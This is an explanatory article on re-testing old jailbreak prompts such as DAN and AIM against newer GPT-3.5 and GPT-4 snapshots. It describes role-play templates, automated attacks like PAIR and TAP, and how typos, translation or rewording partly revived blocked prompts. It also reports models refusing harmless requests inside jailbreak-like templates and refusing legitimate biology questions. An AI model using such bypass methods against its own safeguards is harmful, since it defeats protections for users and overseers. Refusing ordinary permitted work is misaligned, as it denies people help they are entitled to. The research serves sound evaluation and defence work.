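# Re-testing old jailbreak prompts on newer versions of language models

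## What a re-test of an old jailbreak measures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Initial training on internet text doesn't specifically teach a model to refuse requests, so developers add safety training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A safety-trained model asked for working malware will usually reply with a refusal, a short statement that it can't help.

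A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, all from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. They were long, averaging about 555 tokens (word-pieces). Some set up a fictional world, some pretended that the user had special privileges, and many combined several tricks. Most of the text in such a prompt is a template that has nothing to do with the forbidden question and can be reused with any other. This makes it easy for users to share and for researchers to archive and run again on the next version of the model.

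A re-test runs an old jailbreak prompt on a newer model to see whether it still works. The meaning of the result depends on where the developer blocked the jailbreak, which version of the model produced the response, and how many times the researchers ran the prompt.

### Where a patch can sit

A patch is any change by the developer that stops a known jailbreak. Some patches change the model itself, for example through more safety training on examples of jailbreaks. Others leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that checks the prompt or the reply. Shen and colleagues tested three such filters on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the share of successful jailbreaks by 9 percentage points on average, and by 43 points for the most effective prompt. The other two filters lowered the average by only 3 and 2 points.

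Both kinds of patch look the same to a user, who sees only a refusal. Putting a harmless question into the blocked template helps a little in telling them apart. When Shen and colleagues did this with "what is the result of 1 + 1" on a version from November 2023, the model still refused. This showed that the template triggered the refusal rather than the question, and they suspected an undisclosed safeguard.

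That suggests a filter but doesn't prove one. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a developer can also train the model to recognise what a jailbreak looks like and reject it even when the content is benign. Three of the eight models in their benchmark gave unsafe replies less often to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests asked plainly. Such training may explain this, but the models may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the automatic judge may have made mistakes.

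### Which version answered

Programmers can call a commercial model through its API using two kinds of name. One refers to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from 6 November 2023. The other is an alias, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which the provider can point to a new snapshot without the user changing anything.

On 16 February 2024 OpenAI moved this alias from the snapshot of June 2023 to that of January 2024. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, a study they have since extended, were running weekly tests through the alias at the time. Their scores on several text-classification tasks shifted between 12 and 19 February, and OpenAI's release notes explained why. There isn't always a note to find. OpenAI tells users about updates by email, Liu and colleagues write, but some updates come without notification. These are silent updates. (They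 also distinguish minor "updates" within a version from "upgrades" to a new one.)

A researcher who ran a set of jailbreaks through the alias on 15 February 2024 and again two days later would have compared two different models while believing she had tested the same one twice. A re-test therefore needs fixed snapshots that are named in the write-up. Shen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, with snapshots from March, June and November 2023.

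A snapshot's name identifies only the model, so the provider may still change the filters around it. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested commercial models through official APIs. One limitation they list is that they could not see the moderation layers, so they could not attribute a change in behaviour to any particular cause.

### Replaying the text or rerunning the method

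Studies that "re-test old jailbreaks" do one of two rather different things, and the literature often mixes them.

The simpler design is a replay: researchers take the exact text of an archived jailbreak and run it on a newer version. Ford and colleagues worked this way. Their 26 red teamers (people who attack a system in order to find its faults) wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. The team ran the set on models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and later ran the identical set on the successors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the prompts held fixed, a different result has to come from the model, the filters, ordinary randomness or the judging. (The judging did change somewhat, with 17 human raters in the first round and 12 in the second.)

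A regenerated attack keeps the method and throws away the old text. Liu and colleagues used three automated methods, which produced prompts for each version under test:

- GPTfuzz starts from templates written by people, mutates them at random and checks the results with the help of a language model.
- PAIR has one model write a jailbreak prompt and improve it in the light of the target's replies, while another model judges those replies.
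- TAP extends the same idea into a branching search, which drops weak prompts before they reach the target.

An adaptive attack like PAIR rewrites its prompt in response to the model's output, while a replayed prompt is static and stays the same regardless of the output.

If a replay fails on the new version, researchers learn that this exact text no longer works, which is useful because ordinary users can copy it from a website. The underlying weakness may remain, since a filter that recognises a few familiar sentences would give the same result as a thorough repair of the model. Researchers can tell these apart by rewording the prompt and trying again, as Shen and colleagues did after their replays failed. A successful replay is easier to interpret because it shows that whatever the developer changed doesn't reliably stop even the published wording.

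A regenerated attack is more informative about the weakness when it succeeds than when it fails. Success shows that the new version is still vulnerable to that type of attack, even if every archived prompt has stopped working, but it doesn't show whether the developer blocked those prompts. Failure may only mean that the search was too short or that the model writing the attacks was too weak.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define this asymmetry precisely for image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. They re-optimise the attack against each version. They count an image as a regression if no alteration within a set limit fools the old version but at least one fools the new version. In practice, the first condition can only mean that the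 search found no alteration that fools the old version. They found regressions even in updates that were more robust overall.

The most informative re-test would try both the original prompt and a new one generated with the same technique on the same two model snapshots. If the original fails on the newer snapshot and the new prompt succeeds, the patch probably blocks the original wording but not the technique.

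### Success rates and baseline rates

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and different judges can give very different rates for the same attack.

There is also a choice about what to count. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by all attempts, so a request attacked in five ways enters the total five times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common alternative that counts requests: a request is a success if any of up to K replies passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

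chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a jailbreak prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, its attack success rate (ASR) is 1% with one try and about 60% when any success in 90 tries counts. The model is equally safe in both cases, so it makes no sense to compare a one-try ASR on an old version with a best-of-90 ASR on a new one.

An ASR also needs to be compared with a baseline rate, because models answer some "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. The baseline rate is the share of forbidden questions that a model answers when asked plainly. For the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, Shen and colleagues measured a baseline rate of 41.0% and an average ASR of 68.5%. The results differed widely between topics. On illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the share of questions answered from 5.3% to 51.7%. On political lobbying, the model already answered 96.7% of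 plain questions, and the share fell to 89.6% with jailbreaks, mainly because some badly designed templates provoked refusals.

Maple and colleagues include this comparison in their benchmark by sending each request unmodified and then in jailbreak form. Across the eight models they tested, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points.

A re-test needs a baseline for both versions, measured by asking the same questions without the jailbreak. For example, a developer might decide that the new version should give more legal advice. If the question set treats legal advice as forbidden, the attack success rate (ASR) could go up even though no jailbreak had become more effective.

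### The same average, different prompts

Even with fixed snapshots, one judge and a baseline, a drop in ASR can hide prompts that have started to work. The numbers in the following example are invented. A researcher replays 200 archived jailbreak prompts, each carrying one forbidden question, on an old and a new snapshot:

| Invented example | Works on new version | Fails on new version | Total |
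|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Works on old version** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Fails on old version** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The update halves the attack success rate (ASR), from 100 out of 200 prompts (50%) to 50 out of 200 (25%). However, 20 prompts that failed on the old version now work.

To see why the ASR can't show this, write each rate as a sum. The 30 prompts that work on both versions appear in both rates and cancel out when one subtracts them. What remains is:

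change in ASR = (newly working − newly failing) / total

Here the change is (20 − 70) / 200, or −25 percentage points. You can't tell from the 50% and 25% rates alone how many prompts opened. The number could be anywhere from 0, if all 50 prompts that work on the new version also worked on the old one, to 50, if none of them did.

This way of sorting results comes from image classification. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, and calculated the rate of negative flips as a share of all items. For jailbreaks, "right" means that the model resisted, so the invented update has a negative flip rate of 20 out of 200, or 10%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the items that the old model got right, which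 makes the rate 20 out of 100, or 20%. Both definitions are reasonable, but a reader has to know which one is in use.

An average score can hide changes on individual questions, and how much it hides varies. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, which tested accuracy and involved no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it did reliably better on 321 questions and reliably worse on 270.

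*RefusalBench* (2026) tested the same 141 biology prompts on three versions of Claude Opus. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from an answer to a refusal and none went the other way, so a new version doesn't always shift responses in both directions. The test counted refusals, mostly of legitimate research questions, so it doesn't show how jailbreaks would have performed.

### Reopening by chance

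The four-way table also has a weakness, because language models choose their words partly at random. A model usually picks each word or part of a word from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. So a model can refuse a prompt one day and answer the same prompt the next, without any update in between.

In another invented case, each of 200 prompts succeeds 10% of the time on both the old and new versions, so the update has changed nothing. The researcher runs each prompt once per version. A prompt will look newly opened if it fails on the old version (probability 0.9) and then works on the new one (probability 0.1). The expected number is 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18. About 18 more will look newly blocked, and the ASR will stay near 10%. Someone reading the table would report 18 reopened jailbreaks, even though chance produced all of them.

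Real models do vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four fairly small open models 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks, 20 times each at different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judging model was inconsistent. Larsen did not test large commercial models, which may be steadier.

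Running each question only once also makes version comparisons unreliable. When Cacioli compared the two Llama versions this way, results seemed to change on 329 questions. For 83 of them, about a quarter, ten runs per version showed no reliable change. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which results had reliably changed.

So each prompt needs repeated runs on each version, and it matters how the results are combined. Suppose the researcher in the last example makes ten runs per version and says that a prompt "works" if it succeeds at least once. A prompt with a 10% success rate passes that test about 65% of the time. The extra runs then make things worse, raising the expected number of falsely reopened prompts from 18 to about 45. Comparing each prompt's success rates on the two versions fixes this. A change from 0 out of 10 to 1 out of 10 could easily be luck, while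 a change from 0 out of 10 to 8 out of 10 almost certainly isn't.

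## The first re-tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4, spring and summer 2023

### DAN and its numbered successors

The best-known early jailbreak began on Reddit in December 2022, when a college student posted a prompt telling ChatGPT to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character with no rules. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. Other users rewrote it and numbered their versions. DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February 2023, added a points system in which the character lost points for refusing and would cease to exist when they ran out. DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN" followed on 7 February.

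According to Vice, users wrote a new version of the DAN prompt each time OpenAI blocked the last one. When Vice's reporters tried the role-play, ChatGPT agreed to be DAN but wouldn't say the worst word DAN knew or reveal a government secret. A judge who checked only whether ChatGPT took on the character would have counted this as a successful jailbreak.

These reports contain no success rates, but Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) published some in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote *Robustness Over Time*.) They took 78 jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that Alex Albert set up in early 2023. Visitors could add prompts and vote on how well they worked (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all of the 78 prompts relied on some kind of pretence, usually a role for the model to play.

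The team wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put every question into every prompt five times, on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made 31,200 queries, and judged the replies by hand. Each prompt therefore had 200 attempts per model. For four versions of DAN they reported these counts:

| Version | Date listed (2023) | Successes out of 200 | Successes out of 150, without two unrestricted categories |
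|---|---|---:|---:|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March | 200 | 150 |

The last column is a correction calculated from the paper's other results. Two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, had no restrictions. Every prompt succeeded on them every time, which added 50 successes to the total for each version of DAN. Excluding these two categories, DAN 5.0 worked in 29% of attempts rather than 47%.

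Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to patching, saying that OpenAI noticed the older prompts and started to ban them. That fits the story from Reddit, but the counts can't establish it, because the team compared different prompts during one study and had no score for DAN 5.0 from when it was new. Perhaps DAN 5.0 never worked very well and its successors were better written. They also don't state whether the counts come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

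The dates don't help much either. Three versions share one date, and DAN 5.0 had been on Reddit for three weeks by then, so the dates may only record when someone uploaded the prompts to the website. Any patch against DAN 5.0 had barely affected its close relatives DAN 7.0 and 8.6, which still succeeded in at least 97% of attempts on the restricted questions.

### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

The same study gives an early comparison of two model generations under identical prompts. Each percentage below is the attack success rate (ASR) over 1,950 attempts, calculated from the published counts:

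| Type of request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraud or deception | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Violating privacy | 86.4% | 70.1% |
| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Unlawful practices, such as unqualified medical advice | 79.3% | 65.9% |
| Harmful content, such as harassment | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| Political campaigning | 100% | 100% |
| High-risk government decisions | 100% | 100% |
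| **All requests** | **87.2%** | **74.6%** |

(The text of the paper gives 87.2% as GPT-4's average. By the paper's own counts, that is the figure for GPT-3.5.)

GPT-4 resisted more often than ChatGPT in all six restricted categories, with by far the largest improvement on harmful content. Across those six categories, the ASR fell from 82.9% to 66.1%, but prompts that anyone could copy from a website still worked on GPT-4 in about two attempts out of three. Liu, Deng and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that GPT-4 better understands what its output means and so recognises more of what it should refuse.

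They also asked GPT-4 the questions without jailbreaks, and it answered 8 out of 150 in the restricted categories, a baseline rate of about 5%. So the jailbreaks made a large difference on GPT-4. But without a matching baseline for GPT-3.5, it's hard to know whether GPT-4 had become better at resisting jailbreaks specifically or was just more cautious overall.

### AIM in March and June

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured both baselines. They also compared snapshots of the same model, which brings their test much closer to a proper replay. They ran a range of tasks on the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through its API at the time.

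One task used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The team asked each question plainly and then again inside AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), the template with the most user votes on Jailbreak Chat. AIM has the model play an amoral, unfiltered chatbot in a fictional story. The team used the default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and set the temperature to 0.1, which leaves little randomness. They labelled by hand whether each reply answered the question directly.

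| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, asked plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became more cautious on plain questions, so some of the fall in answers under AIM might have nothing to do with jailbreaks. One way to check is to count only the questions it declined without AIM. In March, GPT-4 declined 79 of the plain questions. With AIM it answered 78 questions, at most 21 of which it would have answered anyway, so AIM got it to answer at least 57 of the 79, or 72%. In June it declined 95 plain questions, and AIM got it to answer at most 31 of them, or 33%. Even on the assumptions least favourable to OpenAI, AIM's success rate on questions GPT-4 otherwise declined fell by more than half.

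GPT-3.5's answer rate under AIM fell by only four questions in a hundred, which could easily be chance. When Chen and colleagues gave each GPT-3.5 snapshot the same opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed. The rise from 2% to 8% in the answer rate on plain questions is also small enough to treat with care. If anything, the June version was slightly less cautious than the March version when asked plainly, and AIM still got it to answer almost every time. If OpenAI had a patch for AIM in June, it had not applied an effective one to GPT-3.5.

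### One template, and answers rather than harm

A model can answer a sensitive question directly and still say something vague, wrong or harmless, so an answer rate doesn't measure harm. *Jailbroken* (2023) provides a partial check. It tested the GPT models from 26 April to 1 May 2023, between the dates of the two snapshots, and counted a reply as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request, again judged by hand. Under AIM, GPT-4 gave such replies to 75% of 32 harmful requests and to 86% of a larger set of 317. GPT-3.5 did so for 97% of the 32. These figures are close to the March results of Chen and colleagues, so the high answer rates in March probably reflected harmful answers. There is no similar check on the 31% from June.

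The use of a single template is a bigger limitation. *Jailbroken* also covers three other popular role-play templates from Jailbreak Chat. On GPT-4, two of them worked for 53% and 50% of the 32 requests, and the third, Evil Confidant, never worked, despite having the highest score under the website's own rating. A re-test of Evil Confidant would have started from 0% and could not have shown a decline. AIM was a sensible choice because so many people were using it, but popularity also makes a template an obvious target for a patch, so AIM's decline may be weak evidence about less famous templates.

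Results from only two dates also cannot show whether GPT-4's resistance changed gradually or in one step. Shen and colleagues later compared many more templates across snapshots from March to November 2023.

An older jailbreak can also stop working because the new model is worse at following instructions. AIM is a long set of instructions, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed several kinds of simple instruction much less often in June than in March. When they asked it to put its answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. They think this decline is a main reason GPT-4's behavior changed across tasks, although they suspect a stronger safety layer explains the change on sensitive questions.

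The safety explanation seems more convincing for AIM. Much of the failure on the square-bracket test came merely from capitalising the answer. GPT-4's compliance with an instruction not to apologise fell from 74% to 19%, but the team tested this on the sensitive questions, where a model that refuses more will also apologise more. GPT-4 also refused more of the plain questions, which contain no role to play or elaborate instructions to ignore. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two causes from these data, and a company spokesperson declined to comment on the study for the Scientific American article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

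### Changed behaviour or lost ability

The jailbreak test got much less attention than the paper's results on mathematics and code, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this interpretation confused behaviour with capability. They argued that a model acquires its abilities during its long and expensive initial training. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, cheaper further training that they repeat regularly. A model may therefore still have an ability that it no longer shows in response to a certain prompt.

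Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Accuracy appeared to fall from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking. On code, the June version had added formatting marks around its programs, and the original test counted those programs as failures even if the code was correct.

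Chen and colleagues revised the paper. With an equal mix of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Unlike Chen's team, Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors, which are easy to spot. The revised code results largely support the objection. Once the team stripped out the extra text, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. James Zou, a co-author, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

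None of this undermines the AIM result. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the findings on mathematics and code, not those on sensitive questions. A jailbreak test measures behaviour, and the fall from 78% to 31% is a fall in how often the model answered. One of their wider concerns does apply, because the test used only one template. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list prompt sensitivity as a basic problem in evaluating language models, since a result may reflect the chosen prompt rather than anything lasting about the model.

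Their distinction also affects what a successful patch means. If fine-tuning only suppresses an ability, then GPT-4 in June could presumably still produce the answers it had given in March, and a different prompt might get them out. Later tests also suggest this. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark and archive of jailbreak prompts, tested AIM with 100 harmful requests on GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot and a GPT-4 snapshot from January 2024. AIM failed on every request for both models, though it still worked for 90% of them on Vicuna, an open model. *JailbreakBench* says OpenAI probably patched the template because it was so popular. AIM also failed every time on Meta's Llama 2, however, so a model may not need a patch aimed at this particular text to resist it. On the same two OpenAI snapshots, PAIR, the automated method that writes new prompts for each target, succeeded for 71%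 of the requests on GPT-3.5 and 34% on GPT-4.

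## The November 2023 patch and the paraphrases that got past it

AIM's failure on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 was part of a much wider change. Shen and colleagues ran 184 jailbreak prompts on three snapshots of the model. The prompts worked about as well on the June snapshot as on the March one, but most stopped working on the November one. Misspelling or rewording the blocked prompts partly restored their success rate.

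### Where the prompts came from

The team searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and found 15,140 prompts of all kinds from December 2022 to December 2023. Because people on these sites usually tag what they post, the team counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one or had posted it somewhere devoted to jailbreaks. This produced the 1,405 jailbreaks in their collection. As a check, three people independently sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and almost always agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.925, where 1 means perfect agreement).

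A tag shows what the author was trying to do, but not whether the prompt works. Most authors seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most productive of these, on Discord, refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Many of the 1,405 prompts are variants of one another. To group them, the team counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network. This gave 131 groups, which they call communities, but only 11 contained nine or more prompts. The group they named "Basic" holds the original DAN and its close relatives. Prompts in "Advanced" add tricks such as a pretend developer mode, and those in "Virtualization"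 set the whole attack in a fictional world.

On average, each of the larger prompt groups appeared on seven sources over 208 days, while a small one appeared on two sources over 42 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection. One of their prompt groups, "Anarchy", took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

The Basic group stopped spreading after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may be the reason. This explanation doesn't fit well with their own tests, in which the main prompts still worked about two-thirds of the time on the June snapshot, the latest they tested before November. The ChatGPT website may have had protections that the API lacked, or users may have found better prompts.

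### Thirteen kinds of forbidden question

The team picked five prompts from each of the 11 large groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. These are the 55 main prompts. They also drew 129 prompts at random from the smaller groups.

The questions came from OpenAI's usage policy, which listed what people were not allowed to do with its models. The team used 13 of these scenarios and left out child sexual abuse. Some, such as malware and fraud, are plainly harmful. Others, such as legal opinions and financial advice, are things that many people would be happy for a chatbot to help with. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each scenario, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They then put every question into every main prompt five times:

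13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 55 prompts = 107,250 attempts per model

Each main prompt's attack success rate (ASR) is therefore based on 1,950 attempts, so a fall from 90% to 5% can't be due to chance.

A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. If a prompt asked how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model only explained what a botnet is, the attempt failed. The judge was ChatGLM, an open language model, which was given 15 labelled examples before each decision. Its decisions matched human labels on 89.8% of 400 sampled replies. That is accurate enough to detect a large fall in the success rate, but when the rate is very low, some of the counted successes may be judging errors. Later researchers have also raised wider doubts about automatic judges.

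### What changed in November

| GPT-3.5 snapshot (2023) | 1 March | 13 June | 6 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked plainly (baseline rate) | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 main prompts, average ASR | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Most effective main prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 other prompts, average ASR | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Most effective other prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The small change between March and June matches the earlier result for AIM, which also kept working on GPT-3.5 over those months. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 main prompts (71%), including those that had worked best on the earlier snapshots, fell below an attack success rate of 10%.

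GPT-3.5 answered the same share of plain questions in November as in March, so a general increase in caution can't explain the fall. This makes the result easier to interpret than the AIM test on GPT-4, where the model had also become more cautious about plain questions.

By November, the typical template made the model less likely to answer. The November snapshot answered about 42% of forbidden questions when they were asked plainly, but only about 10% when they were put into one of the main templates. The plain-question rate is high because so many of the questions are mild. In March, the model had answered 78% of the plain legal questions and 80% of the financial ones.

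The average ASR of the 129 lesser-known prompts fell from 61.4% to 16.2%, and the number that worked more than 80% of the time fell from 50 in March to three in November. This suggests the patch was broad, because most of these prompts should have kept working if OpenAI had only compiled a list of famous jailbreaks.

Two of those three came from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT. Three prompts are too few to show that the secrecy of Discord users made a difference. Discord had also supplied half of the best prompts in this set on the March snapshot (8 of the 16 with an ASR above 95%), so two out of three is no surprise. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, but finding these three took a systematic search through a large collection.

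OpenAI did not announce the patch. *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced the November snapshot and listed improvements for programmers, such as longer inputs and a 38% gain in producing set formats, but did not mention jailbreaks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI originally said it would move the alias gpt-3.5-turbo to the new snapshot on 11 December, but it cancelled the switch. Programs that used the alias therefore skipped the November version and went straight from the June snapshot to the January 2024 one, which turned out to be weaker against jailbreaks. Programmers could also keep calling the June snapshot by name, and OpenAI planned to leave it available until June 2024.

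### Refusing to add 1 and 1

Shen and colleagues found that the November snapshot refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside a blocked template, so they suspected a safeguard that reacts to the template itself. They describe this test in one sentence and do not give the number of templates or refusals. They also do not report running it on the March and June snapshots, which would have been a useful control because a template can block harmless questions by accident. In their main experiment, one template made GPT-3.5 decline to write campaign emails on the grounds that the character it was playing had a purely sexual purpose, and such a character might also refuse to do arithmetic.

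Still, the comparison with the baseline supports the same conclusion with far more data. The model answered many mild questions when they were asked plainly but refused them inside the templates, so the templates must have caused a large share of the refusals.

The safeguard could have been a filter or extra training, and OpenAI researchers found a few months later that training can produce this kind of refusal. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. They trained the model to refuse when a user's message conflicted with the developer's instructions and contained nothing else to respond to. Their example is a message telling the model it is now DAN.

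The team left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether the training would generalize to them. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. But the trained model was also more likely than a comparison model without this training to refuse harmless requests inside templates from Jailbreak Chat. This matches the 1 + 1 result, and here training produced it without a separate filter. Wallace and colleagues don't say that OpenAI had trained the November snapshot this way, so their experiment shows only that training is a possible explanation.

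Other researchers have treated this kind of refusal as a known side effect of safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) presents a public training set of 262,000 prompts and responses, which includes harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks so that a model doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks like one. If OpenAI trained the November snapshot on jailbreaks without enough of these harmless counterparts, the model would probably have refused to add 1 and 1 when the request resembled a jailbreak.

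The model may also have been refusing because of the content of the templates themselves. Some require profanity in every sentence, or a character who promotes anything illegal. A model that declines to play such a character will refuse regardless of the question, even if it has no safeguard built specifically to detect jailbreaks.

The idea that the model had become worse at following long instructions is much less convincing here than it was for GPT-4 in June. OpenAI said the November snapshot followed instructions better than before, and a model that lost track of a complicated role-play should still be able to say that 1 + 1 is 2.

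### Misspelling the blocked prompts

To find out how much the safeguard depended on exact wording, Shen and colleagues altered the 55 main prompts in three ways and ran them on the November snapshot again:

- **Round-trip translation:** a translation program turned each prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes some words and phrases along the way.
- **Rewording by a model:** the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt, following one of two different instructions. It refused less than 1% of the time, and the team then simply asked again.
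- **Typing errors:** a program put random typos into 1%, 5% or 10% of the words.

All three methods change the text but are meant to keep the trick, so a prompt that tells the model to play a lawless character still does so afterwards. For each method, the team also counted how many paraphrases it took, on average, to beat the original prompt's ASR:

| Change to the prompt | Average ASR | Paraphrases needed | ASR of the best prompt | Paraphrases needed for the best prompt |
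|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.3% | – | 47.7% | – |
| Round-trip translation | 34.4% | 8.8 | 60.0% | 3.3 |
| Model rewording, first instruction | 37.6% | 8.4 | 68.7% | 3.3 |
| Model rewording, second instruction | 35.9% | 8.8 | 71.4% | 1.6 |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 9.1 | 51.7% | 2.7 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% | 1.7 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 9.6 | 85.7% | 3.0 |

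Every method raised the average. Typos in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that typos work better than translation or rewording. This is true of the best prompt at the 5% and 10% levels, but on average typos gave both the highest result and the two lowest. This may be because typos disguise a template but also garble its instructions, which harms some templates more than others.

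It took fewer than ten attempts to find a paraphrase that beat the original prompt, but most of the originals had an ASR below 10%, so a paraphrase that worked 12% of the time could count as a success. The counts therefore don't measure how many tries it takes to produce a jailbreak that works reliably. The team also doesn't state whether the average ASRs include the paraphrases that failed. If the averages cover only the better versions, they would overstate the recovery for a typical paraphrase.

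Even taken at face value, the recovery was partial. The main prompts had lost 56.8 percentage points between June and November, and paraphrasing restored between 16.6 and 28.5 of them, or 29% to 50% of the loss. The highest average, 38.8%, was still below the 41.6% of questions that the model answered when asked plainly, so across the whole set of questions a typical reworded template was no better than no template. It may have helped with the most harmful questions and hurt with the mild ones, as in March, but the team didn't break the November results down by topic. The best prompts, however, reached 85.7%, about twice the baseline.

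The typos also give some clues about the safeguard. A jailbreak prompt of average length has roughly 400 words, so typos in 1% of them change about four. That is enough to defeat a filter that looks for exact text. If OpenAI had used only such a filter, the ASR should have returned to near its old level, but it reached only 26.9%. Four misspelt words also barely change what a prompt means, so if the model had been refusing purely because of the character it was asked to play, the typos should have made little difference.

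The safeguard therefore seems to have depended on the prompt's wording without requiring an exact match. Either a filter trained on examples of jailbreaks or a model with extra safety training might behave like this, so the typos don't show which one OpenAI used.

### Prompts written afresh for each snapshot

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5 with an attack that uses no template, old or paraphrased. The target model repeatedly rewords the forbidden question in milder language until it gives an answer or reaches 25 attempts. The final prompts averaged only 2.5 words longer than the original questions, so they contained none of the elaborate role-play that a safeguard might recognise.

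For comparison, Takemoto replayed hand-written jailbreaks from an earlier edition of Shen and colleagues' collection, with the same 390 questions. These succeeded for 77.2% of the questions on the March snapshot, 66.1% on the June snapshot and 51.3% on the November snapshot. The freshly written prompts stayed above 80% on all three.

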